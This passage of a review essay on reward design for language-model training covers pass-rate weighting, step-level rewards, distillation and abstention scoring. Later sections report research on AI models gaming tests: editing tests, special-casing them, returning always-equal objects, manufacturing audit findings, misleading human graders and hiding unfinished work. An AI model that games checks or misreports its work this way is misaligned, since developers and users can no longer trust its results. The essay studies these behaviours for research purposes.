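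In effect, any such rule multiplies the ordinary update for a task with pass rate p by a weight w(p). For MaxRL with 16 attempts, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)¹⁵)/p. With unlimited attempts, it would be 1/p.

| Rule | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 14.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
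| Preference for middling tasks, p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

MaxRL did better than GRPO in most of the tests. After 50 rounds of training on school arithmetic problems, a model with 360 million parameters solved 33.2% of test problems on the first attempt with MaxRL and 29.3% with GRPO. When given 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 83.4% of them at least once with MaxRL and 48.8% with GRPO. GRPO had pushed the pass rate on most training problems to either 0 or 100%, where the model could no longer learn from them, whereas MaxRL kept many in between. With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

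The researchers also compared MaxRL with the preference for tasks of middling difficulty. MaxRL did better on image classification, mazes, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. On competition mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 12.6 to 29 times fewer attempts with MaxRL to solve the same share of problems, provided that a perfect checker picked out the correct answers. The researchers implemented the preference for middling tasks by multiplying each update by p(1 − p), as in the bottom row of the table. Bae and colleagues instead used a filter that replaces unsuitable problems with new ones, so tasks that hardly affect the update never fill most of a batch. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against favouring a 50% pass rate through weights, but weaker evidence against the filter.

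This contradicts the claim that 50% is the best pass rate for every learner, but not the idea that a task must be within reach. A model trained with MaxRL still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, and MaxRL gives extra weight to a hard task only after the model has solved it at least once.

For the simple learner with a single preference score, the average update is the weight times p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this is largest at a pass rate of 50%. Under MaxRL, it is largest at about 17% with 16 attempts per task and about 4% with 128. The best difficulty therefore depends on the training rule and the number of attempts per task. A filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% may suit GRPO but discard the tasks from which a model would learn most under MaxRL.

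The length of training matters too. On school arithmetic, GRPO peaked after about 10 rounds, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. The smaller Qwen3 model also did worse with MaxRL at first. Wu and colleagues likewise found that easy examples help most when training is short. A developer with little computation might reasonably prefer easier tasks, while one who can train for longer should include more hard ones.

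The current pass rate is also an imperfect measure of what a learner can reach. Training might raise the pass rate on one task from 1% to 90% and on another from 1% to only 2%. The reachable standard would treat these tasks differently, but filters and MaxRL treat them alike because neither accounts for how the rate will change. MaxRL also gives the most weight to rare successes, including lucky guesses and wrong answers that match an error in the answer key. Its tasks therefore probably need more careful checking than those of a method that concentrates on intermediate pass rates.

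## Machine-learning experiments on partial credit and model answers

A language model may write dozens of steps to solve a mathematics problem and get a single grade for the final answer. If the answer is wrong, training makes all the steps less likely, including the good ones. Grading each step separately would avoid this, but it requires a definition of a good step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) credit a step by how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer, which depends on which model finishes the solution.

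### Measuring progress with a second solver

Setlur and colleagues call the solver that finishes the solution the *prover*. The prover completes the solution many times from the point just before the step, and many times from the point just after it. The difference between the two success rates is the step's progress. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before the step and 50% after it, the progress is 0.20. This is the step's advantage under the prover's policy. The learner's reward for the step is

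Q(s, a) + α × A(s, a),

where Q is the learner's own chance of success after the step, A is the progress measured with the prover, and α sets how much progress counts.

This score is useless with a perfect prover, which always reaches the right answer, even after a mistake or a pointless restatement of the question, so every step scores 1 − 1 = 0. It is also useless with a prover that always fails, because every step then scores 0 − 0 = 0.

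The learner itself is no better as a prover, because ordinary reinforcement learning already changes each step's probability, on average, in proportion to the learner's own advantage. Adding α times that advantage multiplies the average update by 1 + α, which has the same effect as making larger updates with outcome rewards alone.

A useful prover must therefore differ from the learner and still fail sometimes. One way to get one is to let the learner try K times and keep its best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a reliable checker picks out the correct answers, this *best-of-K* prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For example, the learner might succeed 5% of the time after one step and 20% after another.

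| Attempts, K | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.999 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The gap is widest, at about 0.50, with eight or nine attempts. For a more capable learner, extra attempts can narrow the gap instead. If the two success rates are 50% and 80%, it shrinks from 0.30 with one attempt to 0.06 with four. The difference between the two steps would be easier to see with a weaker solver that succeeds 10% of the time after one and 50% after the other.

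The steps that help the prover also have to be, at least roughly, the ones that help the learner. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the learner. The bound rises as progress varies more among the steps the learner takes, and falls if steps that help the prover tend to lower the learner's chances of success.

### Why progress works better than the success rate

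When Setlur and colleagues used strong provers and rewarded each step for the prover's success rate after it, rather than for the change in that rate, the trained models only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still succeed after a rephrasing, so each rephrasing earned nearly the full reward.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding progress under any prover leaves the best policy unchanged, while rewarding success rates can favour a policy that falls short of the best by a third of the maximum reward. In a two-step example, step A allows a continuation worth 1 that the prover always misses, while step B leads to a certain 2/3. If success rates are rewarded, A followed by the right continuation earns 0 + 1 = 1, while B earns 2/3 at each of the two steps, or 4/3 in total. If progress is rewarded, the sums telescope, as with potential-based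 shaping, and A earns 1/3 more than B, which matches the true difference in reward.

The theorem only partly covers the method of Setlur and colleagues, because they credit each step with its own progress and ignore that of later steps. If they included later steps, the prover would have no effect on the average update. Leaving them out lets the prover steer the learner towards particular steps, but also lets it mislead the learner. In the two-step task, a learner that does not yet know the right continuation after A would get no credit for choosing A and would learn to prefer B.

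### Weak provers and strong learners

Setlur and colleagues tested provers on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on MATH, a set of competition problems. They first used the step grades to guide a search, in which the model proposes several next steps, keeps the most promising ones and continues from those. For the 2-billion model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. They also used the three models as provers for one another. The 9-billion model was the best prover for both the 2-billion and 27-billion models, and the 27-billion model did worse when it was its own prover.

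They then used the grades in reinforcement learning with the two smaller models. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the models needed about a sixth as much training data to match the outcome-only result. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both learners, even though both overtook it within a few updates.

This last result does not fit the reachable standard well. Best-of-4 could be seen as a forecast of what the learner will do after training, but a prover that the learner has already surpassed cannot. The weak prover presumably helped because it often failed after a poor step, which made the poor step easier to identify. Setlur and colleagues do not know how to pick the best prover for a learner that keeps changing, so for now a developer would have to find one by trial and error.

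Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a task on which the method failed. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a list of connections that formed a star, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given tip. At first, the model never succeeded. Grading steps by its own future success gave it nothing to learn from, because every continuation failed too. They then graded steps with two stronger provers, which solved 65% and 85% of these problems in a single attempt. About half or more of the step grades were now nonzero, but the Qwen model still solved nothing and often repeated characters until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers solved the problems too differently from the Qwen model.

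Adding easier stars, with five branches of five points, let the model learn the hard task from outcome rewards alone. Not every easy task helped. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly and never to backtrack. An easy task has to exercise the skill that the hard task needs, and a pass rate does not measure that.

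Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of the methods because several had no public code, so an implementation error could explain part of the failure. But the same code worked on a star with three branches of three points, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training. On that task, grading steps by the learner's own success also took fewer rounds than ordinary training. This grading does not change the average update but can make individual updates less noisy.

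### Correct steps and useful steps

Step grades can also record whether each step is mathematically right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful, and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose one of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of a set of problems from the MATH benchmark.

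On recent science and mathematics exams, this reward model picked a correct answer from 100 solutions per question 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, and taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions and labels supplied by a large model. Lightman and colleagues did not use the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results show that step labels help to select answers, but not how well they work for training that model.

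Correctness labels are a form of the ideal standard. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, and treats every solution with an incorrect step as wrong. Under these rules, an ideal solver is certain to succeed until its first mistake and has no chance afterwards, so its progress is 0 for each correct step and −1 for the first mistake. The rules suit a solver that cannot correct its mistakes. Many current models do correct their mistakes, and a corrected mistake would count as a correct step under this definition because a correct solution contains it.

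In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on three kinds of step label: whether a model could still reach the right answer from that step, whether another model judged the step correct, and whether a person did. They tested how often each reward model chose a correct solution from eight candidates, and how well it found the first error in a solution.

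| Source of the step labels | Number of labelled examples | Correct choice out of eight | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later success | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking of the three reverses between the two tests. The differences in choosing solutions are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are large, and human labels did best with less than a third of the data. Models sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, so labelling a step by later success can mark bad reasoning as correct.

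Which label is better therefore depends on what the developer wants. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to take trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, and that a strict grader would discourage them. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* favours correctness labels partly because they reward reasoning that people approve of and can follow. This benefit matters to developers who want to check the model's reasoning, though those who care only about the final answer can ignore it.

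### Step rewards since 2025

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1 but gave up the method. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and they could not stop the model from exploiting a learned grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that they instead graded reasoning tasks by fixed rules and kept reinforcement learning short on tasks such as writing, where no reliable rule exists.

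Exact checks avoid the problem of a learned grader, but the gains so far are modest. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the proof checker graded every step as well as the whole proof. Adding step rewards to outcome rewards raised the share of problems solved by one 7-billion-parameter model from 55.7% to 57.1%, and another model's share from 55.3% to 56.3%. Both also improved by about a percentage point on a second, harder set. The margins of error overlap or touch in three of the four comparisons, so the consistency of the gains is more persuasive than the size of any one gain.

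*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested how a step grader's mistakes affect training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with rules that permit or forbid something, where they could compute the correct grade for every step and then introduce errors on purpose. The model learned to exploit graders that were too generous, while graders that were too strict only weakened the training signal. The researchers recommend leaning towards strictness when a grader cannot be accurate. They used one small model and ran several conditions only once, but the reasoning plausibly applies more widely, since a model can earn an undeserved reward repeatedly and gains nothing from an undeserved penalty.

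Developers can also limit the effect of partial credit. *ProCredit* (2026) adds rewards for progress in many-action tasks, but scales them so that every successful attempt still scores above every failed one. Progress therefore affects the ranking only among attempts with the same outcome. When rewards depend only on success, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail. Progress rewards let it favour the failures that got furthest.

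Jia and colleagues question whether step labels are necessary. They prove that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, as long as the data cover the situations a good policy would encounter. But in their bound, the data needed for a given accuracy can grow with the cube of the number of steps, so a solution ten times as long might need a thousand times as much data. The result also depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. When a language model writes text, each situation includes everything written so far, so two solutions that have diverged never share a situation again, and most of the theorem's benefit disappears. The sixfold saving that Setlur and colleagues measured is better evidence about language models, even though it comes from one family of them.

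### Answers from much stronger models

A teacher can also write out a full solution for the learner to copy. In *distillation*, developers train a model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Researchers working on image classifiers noticed a *capacity gap*, where a better teacher produces a worse student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that small networks often learned less from larger and more accurate teachers, and that stopping the teacher's training early could help. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) narrowed the gap by first training a medium-sized network on the large teacher's outputs, then using that network to teach the small one.

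Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained ten student models on solutions to 7,500 MATH problems. They compared long solutions, full of reflection and checking, with short ones, both from teachers with 32 billion parameters. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with those from a teacher with 3 billion. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

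| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | **19.5** | 16.9 | **20.4** |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | **34.2** | 32.2 | **33.0** |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | **43.4** | **39.7** | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | **48.9** | 47.2 | **48.9** | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | **59.2** | 54.3 | **52.9** | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | **73.0** | 59.3 | **59.5** | 53.0 |

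The four Llama students followed the same pattern. Those with 1 and 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and those with 8 and 70 billion did better with long ones. Only the 1-billion-parameter student did worse with the larger teacher than with the smaller one.

Li and colleagues call this the *small model learnability gap*. Their evidence is stronger for long solutions than for large teachers. All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did worse with long solutions, by as much as 7.1 points. Only three of the ten students did worse with the larger teacher, by 3.5, 1.9 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point difference means little, since one more correct AIME answer moves the average by 0.7 points. Every student with 3 billion parameters or more did at least slightly better with the larger teacher, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student did 6.6 points better.

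Size is probably not the only limit. Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model showed a smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so prior knowledge seems to help a student follow a difficult solution. After training on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions, the words whose probabilities had changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". A small student may learn to pause and reconsider without being able to find the error, much as the constrained learners in Tschiatschek and colleagues' work imitated an ideal demonstration and received almost no reward.

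Students near the boundary learned best from a mixture. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long ones. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportion gave 45.8, about 6 points more than either teacher alone. A small share of material above the student's level therefore helped, even where training only on such material did harm.

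Much stronger teachers can also give a student abilities that its own practice does not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared two ways of improving a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts. Training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, widened the range of problems it could solve. A large difference in size therefore does not by itself put a teacher's solutions out of a student's reach.

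### Teachers that mark the student's own attempts

A student that only copies a teacher's solutions never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so when it later makes an error the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation its training did not cover. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the solution and the teacher grade every word. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use it.

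The most common version works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the student gave the token it wrote a probability of p, and the teacher would have given it q, the grade is

log q − log p.

Suppose the student writes a token to which it assigned a probability of 50%, while the teacher assigns it 5%. The grade is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the student assigns 20% and the teacher 60%, the grade is log(0.6/0.2) = +1.1. When the two agree, the grade is zero. The standard stays fixed because the target is the teacher's behaviour, but the student is graded in situations that its own current behaviour has produced.

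These grades reward resemblance to the teacher, which can make a student worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student model that reinforcement learning had already improved. When they used the version from before that training as the teacher, the student lost all of its gains, as one would expect. They then tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to almost exactly the same level as before. The larger teacher had learned from the same kind of data as the student's earlier version and generated text in much the same way, so training the student to resemble it moved the student back towards its earlier behaviour.

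The student gained much more from a teacher that had something new to teach. The researchers compared that 7-billion-parameter model with a version that had gone through further reinforcement learning, using the student's earlier version as the learner. The student also closed a larger share of the distance to the further-trained teacher, which was the stronger of the two. The same happened with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers. When two teachers had similar scores, the one whose likely next words overlapped more with the student's taught better. The gap in performance between teacher and student is therefore a poor guide to whether the teaching will work.

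Li, Zuo and colleagues fixed some failing cases by training the student on solutions the teacher had written before having the teacher grade the student's own. This made the student's approach similar enough to the teacher's for the grades to be useful guidance. They also found that the grades became less reliable later in a solution. A teacher that has to continue a long, unfamiliar line of reasoning may no longer predict good next words, which is a concern for tasks that take a model hours.

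A model can also be its own teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes self-distillation methods in which a copy of the student receives extra information, such as a worked example or feedback on the attempt, and grades what the student wrote without that information. The teacher and student therefore start with the same habits. These methods rely on the model being better at judging a solution with help than at writing one alone, which is close to Vygotsky's observation about children.

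*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each action the teacher favours by how much it changes the student's expected reward when the student carries on alone. Suppose a student solves a problem 40% of the time using its own approach. The teacher prefers a substitution, after which the teacher would succeed 90% of the time but the student only 10%. Ordinary distillation pushes the student towards the substitution, while this method gives the substitution a weight of 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. That weight is right for the student's current ability but, as in the follow-up example, it can discourage the practice that would raise the 10% success rate.

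## What language models learn from standards they cannot meet

A language model that cannot answer correctly may make up an answer, admit that it doesn't know, or satisfy the grader without doing the task. Most experiments on task difficulty and partial credit count only right answers, so they don't distinguish between these responses.

### Facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested a common suspicion that teaching a model to state facts it has never learned also teaches it to make things up. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short factual questions, collected 170 answers to each, and counted a fact as unknown to the model if none of the answers was right. By this measure, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of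 unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when results were best, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and it did worse on the test. Across their runs, test accuracy was close to

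36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%, while learning everything gives 36.4%. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model less accurate about who founded a company.

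*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible reasons for such hallucinations, both from other studies. The first is that a model becomes more likely to produce newly learned names, even where they are irrelevant. The second is that it answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses it learned for unfamiliar questions in training, so if those were confident names, it produces a confident name. If the second explanation is right, changing those training responses should change the model's behaviour, and Gekhman and colleagues found that it did. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for that half with "I don't know". The table converts their results into shares of all test questions.

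| Response taught for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Stopped at the best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The correct answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped at the best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, the change lowered the share of right answers by 6.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 34.6 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it.

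Training only on facts the model always got right also gave lower accuracy (40.5%) than training on facts it sometimes got right (43.6%). These figures come from one model giving very short answers, so they may not carry over to essays or code.

### The price of "I don't know"

Grading can encourage a model to guess even if nobody teaches it new facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing (0.2 points) than by admitting ignorance (0 points).

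They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With a threshold of 50%, an error loses 1 point, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). "I don't know" still scores 0, so answering is better only when its expected score is positive.

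| Penalty for an error | Threshold | 20% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The penalty has a similar effect when GRPO grades answers against their group average. Suppose a model answers a question ten times, admitting ignorance five times and guessing five times, and one guess is correct. Without a penalty, the average is 0.1, so the correct guess gets +0.9 and the other nine answers get −0.1 each. The five guesses total +0.5 and the five admissions −0.5, so training makes guessing more common. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess, the average is −0.3, and the guesses total −1.5 and the admissions +1.5. The penalty also helps when every guess is wrong, because each admission then gets +0.5 and each guess −0.5, whereas right-or-wrong grading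 gives no signal.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise for these benchmarks will keep producing models that guess. This scoring creates an incentive to guess, but that alone doesn't establish how much fabrication it causes. Some fabrication starts before any grading. According to their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

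An ideal learner would know every answer, so a grader using that standard marks "I don't know" as a failure. But when a model can't find the answer, saying so is the best response it can reach. The grader again has to predict what the model could learn, because it may be able to answer the question after more training, and rewarding it for giving up makes it less likely to try.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and abstaining 0.25, answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds 25%.

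*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a more generous rule, giving "I don't know" the same full point as a right answer. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions about obscure facts, and its accuracy on those it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On difficult science questions, it abstained 27.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. But an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 points on average, while abstaining earns 1. The model would therefore maximise its reward by never answering, though training evidently stopped well short of that.

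### Tests that no honest program can pass

In programming tasks, models can do more than guess to meet an impossible standard. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written tasks. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measured how often the models cheated.

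ImpossibleBench altered programming tests in two ways, either changing one expected result or adding a second test that contradicted the first. In tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects with many files, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time with one changed result and 54% with contradictory tests. In short programming exercises with one changed result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

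Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the required result, or that counted calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs. Another method was to return an object that compared as equal to anything. The table shows how two changes affected cheating on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
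| Stricter instructions | Short exercises | 92% → 1% | Over 85% → 33% | – |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | 66% → 54% | – | 55% → 50% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | Software projects | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% | Much smaller fall |

The option to stop gives the model a legitimate way to finish, much as credit for "I don't know" does. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The students who overstated their word counts after missing a goal behaved similarly.

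The models in this study are now more than a year old, but a later measurement suggests that the problem persists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR used different tasks, which were not designed to be impossible, so its rates can't be compared with those in this study.

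*ImpossibleBench* measures how already trained models behave on tasks whose standards they cannot meet. It does not train them on those tasks, so it cannot show that the models learned to cheat from impossible standards.

### From cheating to seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training models on obvious *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, made them misbehave in unrelated situations. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) says that reward hacking might spread to behaviours such as deception, sabotage of research and autonomous cyberattacks.

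A partial remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model still takes the shortcut and gets the reward, but it no longer breaks an instruction by doing so, and the misbehaviour spreads less. So what a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on the standard it was told to follow.

Højmark and colleagues studied a broader tendency, *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one then behave alike. To separate the two, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences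 swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
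| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the law, the results changed little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

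In a related test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack followed the grader far more than the original did. Swapping the grader's preferences moved its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original. The effect may not occur in every training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such increase.

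Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run without varying how reachable its standards were. Researchers studying which traits training favours have mostly asked other questions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking, because attending to the grader helps in almost any task. That prediction is not about whether an honest attempt can pass the tasks. The link between unreachable standards and reward-seeking is therefore an inference.

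There is a reasonable argument for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits spread through a population. In its simulation, traits that never appeared in the reward function still became more common if they went along with high reward. In the simplest case, a trait's share changes in proportion to

share × (1 − share) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

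Suppose a model writes 20% of its programs to recognise the tests. On ordinary tasks, 70% of these cheating programs pass, compared with 60% of the honest ones. The pressure towards cheating is the product of the two shares and the gap in pass rates, or 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. On impossible tasks, 50% of the cheating programs pass and no honest ones do, so the pressure is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. The pressure is five times as strong as on ordinary tasks because honest programs no longer receive any reward. If the model never cheats, however, the pressure is zero because there is no cheating to reward.

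Developers can create such tasks by accident. Many of the problems that Chen and colleagues' model had failed 64 times were incomplete or had wrong recorded answers. A wrong answer key penalises honest work and rewards any response that happens to match it.

### Partial credit for work that looks right

Partial credit can reduce the incentive to cheat. If one of ten tests is impossible to pass without cheating, all-or-nothing grading gives 0 to a program that honestly passes the other nine and 1 to a program that cheats. If each test is worth a tenth of a point instead, the honest program gets 0.9, and cheating adds only 0.1.

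GRPO can cancel this advantage because it divides grades by their spread. If half the group scores 0.9 and half scores 1, the grades after division are −1 and +1, exactly as they would be for scores of 0 and 1. Partial credit helps when the group also contains worse work. With two cheating programs, three honest ones and three that pass nothing, the grades are:

| Grading | Cheating program | Honest program | Program that passes nothing |
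|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| A tenth of a point per test | +0.90 | +0.68 | −1.29 |

But a program could also score 0.9 by recognising nine tests and returning the expected results without solving the problem, so partial credit is useful only if the parts that earn it are hard to fake.

People who grade finished answers also give credit to work that merely looks right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference from them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people approved of more answers, but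 the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

The graders in that study wanted correct answers but could not always tell which answers were correct, so the model got full credit for persuasive mistakes. A grader who holds to the ideal standard has the same problem whenever the work is too hard to check. Lowering the standard adds another risk if graders reward a sensible-looking attempt without checking whether any part of it is right.

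In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. One reward scored how worrying the findings were, and the other was a pass or fail for detecting a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. A stricter pass mark would not have been enough, because the pass-or-fail reward also encouraged unsupported conclusions. Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers also had to include models with no hidden behaviours to stop the auditor from raising false alarms.

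### Small faults that grow

Shaping can lead a learner from one fault to a worse one. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that let it game the reward in increasingly serious ways. In the first, it could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. In later tasks, it could do so by praising a user's poor work or changing a checklist to hide that it had not finished a task.

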